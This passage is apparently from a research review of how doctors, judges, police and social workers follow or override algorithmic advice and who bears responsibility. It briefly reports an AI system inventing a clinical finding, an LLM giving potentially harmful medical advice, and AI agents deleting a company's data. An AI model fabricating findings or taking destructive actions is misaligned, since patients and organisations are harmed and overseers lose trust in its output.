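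*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a different program, Google's, working alone on 115,973 past British mammograms, and compared it with the first radiologist to read each one. The system caught 54.1% of cancers and the radiologists 43.7%, but it correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with the radiologists' 95.2%. Both sensitivities are far below the Swedish ones, at least partly because the study counted cancers that appeared over 39 months. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough from the old that the system's threshold needed resetting.

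*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another design, used in a study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the program's result, so they did not have to weigh its advice as they read. Any mammogram the program scored above a cut-off then went to a group discussion, even if both radiologists had cleared it. This design also did better than conventional reading.

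Marking suspicious areas helps in colonoscopy too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when a program helped them and in 40.4% when it didn't. Most of the gain was in small adenomas, and the trial did not measure cancer itself. The review also reports a before-and-after study in which doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% once they had used AI routinely. The drop could be a negative skilling effect, though other things may have changed over the same period.

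### Language-model advice in Nairobi clinics

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example of what a program called AI Consult can do. Vyonne Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. The program displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The program could not have found the defect without her examination, but it drew her attention to the heart rate, which she had passed over.

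AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes at each stage of a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has a comment the clinician can choose to open, and red for a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on but can then ignore. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, employs mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for a year.

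*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial covering 39,849 visits, in which Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the program rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about six fewer per hundred visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about seven fewer).

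These ratings may overstate the benefit of AI Consult, because the doctors judged care from written notes, and the program prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Penda telephoned patients eight days later, but only about 40% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

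It is hard to judge the quality of care from patients' own reports. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones. Perhaps some had come for an antibiotic and were satisfied when they got one.

The program made much less difference in its first month, when treatment errors fell by 4%, which could be chance. About 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then began coaching. It chose a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the program, and showed clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. Penda had also made the program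 faster during the first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

Clinicians with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of their visits in which the first check came up red fell from 45% to 35%, with no similar fall among clinicians without it. Those with the tool may have become better clinicians, or may only have learned to write notes that the program would not flag.

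### A second trial in the same clinics

A second trial tested whether AI Consult affected patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, a missed diagnosis or a death.

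Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment could reverse the result because one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the others. If treatment failed more often at that clinic, the raw figures would make the program look worse than it was. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that patients benefited.

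Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. One of the researchers told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the group without AI may have used the program that spring and kept what they learned.

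As in the first study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians was also more likely to rate their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of those cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified only 28% of the time. Unlike the first study, this trial added no incentives to use the program.

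Clinicians sometimes followed bad advice as well as ignoring good advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice from an earlier version of the program. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the visits. The program gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 67 of those. A follow-up found no patient whom the advice had harmed. But the clinicians were probably not filtering the advice well, since they left most of their notes unchanged and still adopted more than half of the potentially harmful advice.

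Neither Nairobi trial tested GPT-4o alone, and it could not have examined a patient. Studies based on written cases can include a machine-alone arm. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a randomised trial in which physicians scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and only 76% with access to it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Specialised systems may be easier to use well. In O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 past patients who might have inherited heart disease. Significant errors appeared in 13.1% of the assessments made with Google's AMIE system and 24.3% of those made without it. The cardiologists could question AMIE, and in one case this led it to withdraw a made-up finding about a patient's heart muscle. The assessments did not affect any patient's care.

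### Deciding which families to investigate

Child-protection agencies receive more reports of possible abuse or neglect than they can investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to follow up. They investigated about 30%. The trial, which covered 4,681 children, randomised households so that the teams could see a risk score for half of them.

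The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5% for a child who scored 1 and 48% for a child who scored 20. The score relied mostly on the family's history with the agency, nearly all of which the workers could have looked up themselves. It did not take the new allegation into account. The tool did not recommend a decision, and workers did not have to look at it, though their notes show that they did in at least 73% of cases.

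Grimon and Mills measured harm through hospital records, which neither the workers nor the tool's developers had seen. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, down from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the index. All six fell, but none significantly at the 5% level, so the evidence that children were safer is promising but not firm.

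Workers with the scores chose different children to investigate at each level of risk, but they did not investigate more children overall or more of the high-scoring ones. Children whom workers decided not to investigate later suffered less harm in the group with scores. Among the children workers did investigate, officials found an injury in about 11% of cases with the score and 6% without it.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus on what was new in the report. The teams' notes give some support for this explanation. With the score available, workers more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

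A high score alone was also a poor reason to send an investigator. In the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit might have added little. Workers may have been judging where a visit would make a difference, which the score did not estimate. Or perhaps any number on the screen would have reminded them to think about history. For 11% of the children in the group with scores, workers tried to see the score but the system was down, and these children did no better than those in the control group. That suggests the score itself mattered, but the comparison is small.

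The trial could not include a machine-only arm, because the law requires some allegations to be investigated whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the rule's favour, that children investigated by workers but not selected by the rule would have been no worse off without an investigation. Even so, workers with the score appeared to do slightly better than the rule under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps. The difference was not statistically significant, so complementarity is plausible here but unproven.

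The simulation also suggests that following the score alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did unaided. In the trial itself, workers without the score investigated Black children with below-average risk far more often than other children at similar risk. With the score, this gap largely disappeared, but the evidence is tentative because only 170 children in the trial were Black.

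### Whom to remind about student aid

The social workers may have made up for a score that measured risk instead of effect. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) examined what happens when nobody corrects for such a score. They used data from two experiments that sent texts and emails about renewing federal financial aid to randomly chosen students at community colleges in New York. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

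Because the experiments had assigned reminders at random, Athey and colleagues could estimate how well several rules would have worked for choosing which half of a college's students to remind. The best approach gave priority to students who were neither the most nor the least likely to apply on their own. Reminding those most likely to apply also did well, but reminding those least likely to apply did very badly, although that would be the natural choice. They estimated that their preferred rule would obtain about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% for picking half the students at random.

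A simple model shows why reminders can help most among students with a middling chance of applying. Suppose a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by 1.3, roughly enough to raise a 37% chance to 43%.

| Chance of applying without a reminder | Chance with a reminder | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 56.5% | 6.5 |
| 90% | 92.1% | 2.1 |

A student at 90% has little room to improve, and one at 5% probably has a bigger obstacle than forgetfulness. Some students with low percentages had left college, and Athey and colleagues found that reminders had less effect on students who were no longer enrolled.

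The results support estimating effects before choosing whom to help, but they also show how hard that is. Athey and colleagues first used a causal forest, a method that repeatedly divides students into similar groups and compares those who got reminders with those who did not. Its estimates were noisy, and a simpler model, which starts from a prediction of how likely each student is to apply unaided, was substantially better at choosing whom to remind. This risk prediction was useful once the experiment had shown how risk related to the effect of a reminder.

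The best rule for choosing which students get reminders may not be the best rule for choosing who gets other kinds of help. A college that cares most about its struggling students could offer them something stronger than a text message, such as an appointment with an adviser, but it would need another experiment to learn who benefits from that.

### What the successful trials have in common

| Trial | Who or what the trial randomised | What the professional saw | Main result | Machine-alone arm |
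|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Women | Marks on images that the program had sorted by risk | More cancers found, with 44% less reading | None |
| Nairobi clinics, first study | Clinicians | Comments on their notes | Fewer errors in the notes, no clear effect on patients | None |
| Nairobi clinics, second trial | Clinicians | Comments on their notes | Better-rated notes, no clear effect on patients | None |
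| Child protection | Households | A risk score | Probably fewer injuries | Simulated only |
| Student aid | Students | Nothing, as no professional chose | Targeting the students least likely to apply did worst | Rules compared afterwards |

These trials differ in so many ways that comparing them can suggest what makes a decision aid work but cannot prove it. One possible factor is that people have information the machine lacks. The social workers had the new allegation, and the clinicians in Nairobi could examine the patient. But the bail judge also knew things the score left out, and that trial found no clear gain. The radiologists improved even though the program examined the same images as they did. Private information may therefore help people do better than a machine, but it may not be enough, or always necessary, for the machine's advice to improve their decisions.

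The idea that advice helps by directing attention fits more of the results. The marks on a mammogram, the warning about a baby's heart rate and the summary of a family's history all pointed professionals to something worth examining, but the professionals still had to work out what it meant. The bail score came with a recommended decision, which the judge could adopt without re-examining the case. This difference might explain the contrasting results, but chance might too, since the bail data could not rule out a sizeable benefit.

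The case for feedback rests mainly on Penda's coaching, which fits Berger and colleagues' finding that people in laboratory studies tended to do better with an AI when they learned the right answers. But the coaching told clinicians how often they left the program's warnings unresolved, not whether the warnings were correct, so it could teach people to follow a bad program as readily as a good one. Penda could separate the effects by giving AI Consult to all its clinicians and randomly choosing which to coach and which to tell how their patients fared.

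## Records of systems in use: how often officials override, and how well

Records from systems in use cover far more decisions than any trial, and they can show how often officials go against the advice. It is harder to tell whether the officials were right, because no one can usually see how the alternative would have turned out. Studies of judges, hiring managers and child-welfare workers have found partial ways around this problem.

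### Spanish police and a domestic-violence score

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators. A program called VioGén adds up the weighted answers and rates her risk of another attack. Until 2025 the ratings were negligible, low, medium, high and extreme. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that police guard women at extreme risk around the clock, while women with low ratings mainly get follow-up calls.

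Officers can raise the rating if they know something that the form leaves out, but they cannot lower it. The protocol that took effect in June 2025, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), keeps this rule and abolishes the "negligible" rating.

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the computed rating in 95% of cases. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had no access to the system's data and took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Officials gave The New York Times about the same figure in 2024, but BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* also traces it to 2014, so the figure may describe an early version of VioGén's form. Since 2019 VioGén has automatically raised some low ratings when a separate set of indicators points to a risk of homicide.

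People who know the system say officers so rarely override the rating partly because they lack time and training. A police union told The New York Times that in some places a single officer is responsible for more than 100 women, and Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the rating more when the pandemic increased their workload. Two policewomen interviewed for a University of Valencia study, Martínez Garay (2025), *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, praised the ministry's courses but said there were not enough places for everyone.

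Officers may also agree with the program because an official number protects them from blame. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén and similar police efforts, told The New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". Martínez Cristóbal, drawing on legal and institutional documents, likewise argues that defensive habits in the civil service lead professionals to set aside their own judgment. These explanations are plausible, but they are mostly observers' views, and none is based on measurements of why officers agreed with the program.

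An officer who knows only what is on the form has little basis for overriding the rating. In January 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. Police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. Her neighbours told The New York Times that police had not interviewed them, and police wrote in a report that she was tired and wanted to go home.

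### What a 5% override rate can mean

Officials may accept advice 95% of the time because it is good, rather than because they defer to it blindly. Martínez Garay describes a 2016 study by López-Ossorio and colleagues that followed 407 women for three months after VioGén had rated them.

| VioGén's rating | Women | Reported a new attack within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 211 | 3 |
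| Low, medium or high | 196 | 17 |

An officer who could see three months ahead would have raised only 3 of the 211 negligible ratings, or 1.4%. Over longer periods, more ratings would need raising. According to interior ministry figures in The New York Times, about 8% of women with negligible ratings and 14% of those with low ratings have reported further harm. Eticas reports that 45% of active cases in 2021 had a negligible rating and 42% a low one. On those figures, an officer with perfect foresight would raise between 9% and 10% of all ratings (0.45 × 8% + 0.42 × 14%).

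Officers cannot foresee attacks, so 5% may be close to what good judgment would produce. It may also be much too low, or officers may be raising the wrong women's ratings. To find out, researchers would have to compare women whose ratings officers raised with similar women whose ratings they left alone. Even that would be difficult, because a higher rating brings more protection, which makes another attack less likely. The criminologist Juan José Medina told the BBC that there are no good answers about how police use the tool, because nobody has done the studies.

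The deaths don't clearly show how well the ratings work either. The New York Times found ratings for 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them, and 55 (56%) had been rated negligible or low. In 2024, about 83% of active cases had ratings that low. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years, but women with higher ratings seem to have been several times likelier to be killed, even with more protection. In March 2026, Comunidad de Madrid (2026) called for a review of the new version because three of the last four women killed in the region had low ratings. If most women have low ratings, even a fairly informative score would produce a count like that.

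The override rate also leaves out much of the officers' influence. The policewomen told Martínez Garay's team that nearly every item on the form, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive, calls for judgment. An officer who is worried about a woman can answer "yes" to a doubtful item and get a higher rating without an override. An officer who disbelieves her can answer "no" and get a lower one, even though the rules forbid lowering the result.

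Prison staff in Catalonia appear to agree just as often with RisCanvi, a program that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, among other things. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a senior official said the staff who check its results reach the same rating in at least 95% of cases. But in data from 2014, more than four in five of its predictions of reoffending did not come true.

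A prisoner can be a high risk and still not reoffend, so this does not mean that staff should have rejected four in five of the high ratings. However, Martínez Garay found that RisCanvi was much better at identifying low-risk prisoners than high-risk ones. Careful staff would therefore override its high ratings more often than its low ones, but an overall rate of agreement cannot show whether they do.

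### Polish job centres

Poland's experience shows that officials can keep a program's answer without believing it was right. From 2014, job centres interviewed unemployed people using a computerised questionnaire, and a program sorted them into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, 2% were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third, which reduced their chances of getting help.

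Clerks were allowed to change a profile, but the Polish digital-rights group Fundacja Panoptykon found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Its study used statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Clerks had little time to consider each case, some feared trouble with their supervisors, and some assumed that the computer was objective.

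Yet AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. Confidence in the program therefore cannot be the main reason that clerks left its results alone. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category.

Unemployed people could not easily force a correction either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling shut many people out of job programmes and left them no right of appeal. The tiny override rate reflected the rules and the workload at least as much as the clerks' opinion of the advice. The government eventually decided to scrap the system.

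### Using lenient judges to check strict ones

Bail records have the selective labels problem, since nobody sees whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) partly solved this for New York City, where the judge a defendant faces depends largely on who is on duty. Judges who work in the same court at similar times should therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more than others.

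Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. The researchers take the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and let a program pick the 10 riskiest to jail.

| Who chooses | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge, then the program jails 10 more | 80 | 12 |

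The strict judge and the program each end up with 80 people released, but 3 fewer of those released under the program miss court. Since chance made the two groups alike, the difference must come from whom each chose to jail. The method never has to guess what a jailed person would have done, because the program jails only people whom a judge had released.

Estimating the program's citywide effect requires guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, based on released defendants with similar records. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that the program could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then missed court.

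These judges had not seen the program's predictions, so their disagreements with it were not overrides. A disagreement also need not be a mistake about risk. A judge might knowingly release a risky defendant because the defendant would otherwise lose his job or leave his children without care. If the defendant then missed court, the release would be an error by the program's standard, although the judge might make the same decision again.

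### Separating mistakes from values

The economist Ashesh Rambachan devised a test that allows for differences in values and applied it to 758,027 bail decisions in New York City. He estimated that at least 20% of judges there make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News.

The test relies on the threshold formula, in which a judge's threshold for jailing someone depends on the judge's values. Whatever the threshold is, the people the judge releases should have an average risk no higher than it, and the people the judge jails should have an average risk no lower. If the released members of one group are riskier on average than the jailed members of another group could have been, no single threshold can explain the judge's decisions.

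Lenient judges again supply the missing information. Suppose a strict judge sees 100 older defendants and releases 60, of whom 6 miss court. A lenient judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 95, of whom 13 miss court. Even if all 5 defendants the lenient judge jailed would have missed court, the total would be only 18 out of 100. So at most 12 (18 minus 6) of the 40 defendants the strict judge jailed, or 30%, would have missed court.

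Suppose that 40% of the younger defendants whom the strict judge released missed court. The older defendants whom the judge jailed had an average risk of at most 30%. By jailing some of the younger defendants and releasing the same number of older ones, the judge could have reduced missed court dates without jailing more people.

The judge could still reply that jail harms young people more, which would justify a higher threshold for them. The test therefore depends on which characteristics a judge may treat as important in themselves, and the more of these there are, the harder it is to prove a mistake. Courthouse News also reports that at least 32% of judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility, meaning that no consistent way of weighing the outcomes could explain them.

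Both figures are minimums, since a judge can make mistakes that the test does not detect. They are also shares of judges, so they do not mean that a fifth of bail decisions are wrong. They do not show that a program should take over, either. Rambachan found that fully replacing judges would have "ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective".

### Judges who override an algorithm

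In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges who had an algorithm's recommendation. The records come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from NBER, an American economics research organisation.

The study compares each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. This requires knowing how all the defendants with a given score would have behaved if released, including those whom judges jailed. The researchers estimate this from the differences between judges. Suppose that, among defendants with the same score, judges who release 60% see misconduct in 12% of those they release. For judges who release 75% the figure is 15%, and for judges who release 90% it is 18%. If the trend continues,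 a judge who released everyone would see misconduct in 20%. This last figure is the weak point because it is an extrapolation, as no judge releases everyone.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them did no better than if they had chosen at random which cases to override. This supports Grove and Meehl's suspicion that most departures from a formula are mistakes.

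But *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* also reports some of the sound overrides that Grove and Meehl had thought possible. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Some evidence suggests that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. The court as a whole would probably do better by following the algorithm, but better still if it could identify the few judges whose overrides help.

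The result seems to conflict with the Dane County trial, in which the judge ordered less needless cash bail than the score would have. The judge did better there partly because the score's cut-off was harsher. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate constant, so they measure whether a judge chooses the right people to release, not whether the judge is more lenient than the algorithm. The Dane County trial also had only one judge, who may have been one of the minority with good judgment, so its result is weak evidence of how other judges would do.

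### Managers who make exceptions

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern outside the courts. They studied 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs, which workers often left within months. The companies introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whom they liked. After the test was introduced, new workers stayed about 15% longer.

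Nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, so the researchers looked at exceptions, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If those managers had made exceptions because they noticed something the test had missed, their workers should have stayed at least as long as other managers' workers. Green applicants whom managers passed over at first and hired later also tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen over them.

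Companies did not assign managers or applicants at random, so managers who made many exceptions might have had weaker green applicants to choose from. The comparison with green applicants hired later partly addresses this problem, because managers had earlier turned those same applicants down. Managers might also have been choosing people who worked faster but left earlier. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of such a trade-off where they had data on output.

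### A fault in a child-welfare score

The evidence is more favourable to overrides in a case where the advice was faulty. Since 2016, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a technical fault gave the program some wrong information, which made some families' scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the ones the staff had seen.

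Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This held even for very high scores, when they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Suppose two families both had a displayed score of 18, but the correct score was 18 for one and 9 for the other. Staff would have been more likely to dismiss the report about the second family. They must have been using other information, such as what the caller told them or what was in the family's file.

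This method avoids the problem of unobserved outcomes because it compares staff decisions with the corrected score. But a corrected score is still only a forecast, and the study does not show that children were safer. Staff followed some of the wrong scores, but they did much better than the doctors in the heart-sound experiment, at least in that they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them to look for errors.

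The source of the information may explain some of the contrast with VioGén. In Allegheny County, the program calculated the score from government records while the worker listened to the caller, so the worker could check the score against separate evidence. In Spain, the officer's main evidence is the woman's own account, most of which the officer has already entered in the form. If that account is incomplete, the officer and the program will usually both be wrong.

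### Kentucky, and protection from blame

Officials' use of advice can also change over time. In June 2011, a Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people. These effects faded as judges returned to their old habits, so a study of only the first few months would have overstated the law's effectiveness.

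Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used the same change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. According to *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023), judges had seen risk scores before June 2011. From then on they also received recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores were below a cut-off. Defendants just below and just above the cut-off had almost the same predicted risk, so if a gap in their treatment appeared after the change, the recommendation probably caused it.

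In an invented example, judges set lenient bail for these percentages of defendants:

| | Just below the cut-off | Just above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2011 | 30% | 28% |
| After June 2011 | 42% | 30% |

Leniency rose by 2 points above the cut-off, where only the general climate had changed. Without the recommendation, it would presumably have risen by 2 points below the cut-off as well, to 32%. It reached 42% instead, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 10 points, or about 31%. In the real data, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in such marginal cases. As McKay (2025) writes in *Who decides?*, the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same.

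One explanation is that recommendations protect judges from blame. A judge who releases someone on his own initiative takes the criticism if that person commits a crime, but if an official recommendation favoured release, he can point to it. Albright concludes that the results are consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what lawmakers wanted, or found it easier to follow a default than to justify departing from it. Under each of these explanations, judges agree with the recommendation more often without learning anything new about the defendant.

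Albright's and Stevenson's findings are compatible. A recommendation can have a large effect on people near a cut-off but a small effect on the total number released. Albright's data also end in 2013, before some of the fading that Stevenson describes.

Fear of blame can also lead judges to detain more defendants. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges who had to win competitive elections to keep their posts. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly afterwards, their release decisions returned to normal. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving how they used it.

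## Moral responsibility and the assignment of blame

The elected judges who were more likely to follow recommendations to detain before an election were probably thinking about who would be blamed if a released defendant committed a crime. Whether an official deserves blame for such a decision is a different question from whether she will be blamed. Philosophers have mainly studied the first question, and experiments with mock jurors help answer the second.

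### Knowledge and control

Most accounts of moral responsibility set two conditions. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, writes that a person is responsible for an action only if he knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. Ignorance excuses a person only when it isn't his fault.

A judge who signs a program's recommendation has control in the formal sense, because she could refuse. It is harder to decide whether she knew enough to be blamed. Suppose a clerk forgets to enter two of the burglary suspect's convictions, the program puts him in a low-risk group, and the judge releases him. He then breaks into another house. If the convictions were in a file on her desk, she could have known about them. If nobody in court had any way of finding them, blaming her would be unfair. If the file was there but the court gave her four minutes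 per hearing, whoever set the timetable shares the responsibility.

One way to test a radiologist's part in a missed diagnosis is to ask whether she would have caught it had she looked more carefully. The answer to this retrospective counterfactual is often uncertain. Suppose she glances at a scan, sees that the detection program raised no alarm, and misses a bleed in the brain. Suppose also that a careful reading would find 30 of every 100 bleeds that both the program and a quick glance miss. Her haste would then have caused the harm in 30 of 100 such cases, but nobody can tell whether this was one of them. She deserves criticism for carelessness in all 100, because she was equally careless in each. Anyone who studies the scan afterwards knows that there is a bleed to find, which makes it look easier to spot than it was.

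The test is most informative when further investigation would have produced information that the program lacked. The Spanish police who accepted a low rating for Lobna Hemid had not interviewed her neighbours. An interview might have given them a reason to raise the rating, which they could not have found by studying the rating for longer.

People's sense of their own responsibility seems to follow the two conditions. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 274 people watched ten videos from a delivery drone that kept running into problems such as bad weather. Participants had seven seconds to choose among six actions. For some participants, an AI had blocked two, four or five of the six actions as unsafe. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

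Participants with only one action left felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to it. They could still have rejected the remaining action, but participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. They judged the system's developer to be no more or less responsible than the other groups did.

People felt about as responsible when they had two options as when they had six. As Faas and colleagues point out, a designer could exploit this by offering one sensible option and one absurd one, so that the person would feel responsible without having had a real choice. A feeling of responsibility is therefore poor evidence that someone met the conditions for it, and the lack of that feeling is no better evidence that they didn't. Most of the analysts who adopted an AI agent's arguments never mentioned the agent, though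 its influence on them was large.

### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Machines that learn make the knowledge condition harder for everyone to meet. Matthias explains that we usually hold the operator responsible when a machine works as its manual describes, because the manual lets the operator predict what the machine will do. When the machine does not work as described, we usually hold the manufacturer responsible. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that keeps adjusting itself to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control over what the machine did to be justly held responsible for it.

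Having a person approve every decision may not close the responsibility gap. In a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias called having an expert verify each diagnosis "the trivial solution", but objected that the program was meant for places without experts and that nobody would need it if an expert were always available. However, hospitals with many experts now use such programs to work faster or miss less. Matthias also argued that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do. If he is right, the gap remains when a doctor approves a recommendation without any means of checking it.

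Those who deny that there is a responsibility gap reply that somebody chose to use the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knew when she tossed it that she couldn't predict how it would land, and she can't blame the coin. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, make a related point about AI agents that delete a company's data. People set the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use, and calling the agent "autonomous" hides those choices. But they also think responsibility can get lost, because no single person controls every step.

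Matthias answers the coin argument by pointing out that knowing 97% of lifts run almost perfectly does not tell anyone which lift will fail or when, so he thinks such figures don't help assign responsibility. He is only partly right, because a hospital that knows its program misreads 3 scans in 100 is responsible for accepting that rate and should be able to justify it to patients. It doesn't follow that a doctor who signed one of the misread scans is to blame for the error. It can be clear who owes the patient an explanation even when nobody is to blame for a particular error. Matthias notes that society already deals with accidents that are nobody's fault by spreading the cost, for example through insurance.

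### The nearest human

In practice, people often blame someone for an outcome whether or not that person had control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the person nearest the technology, takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

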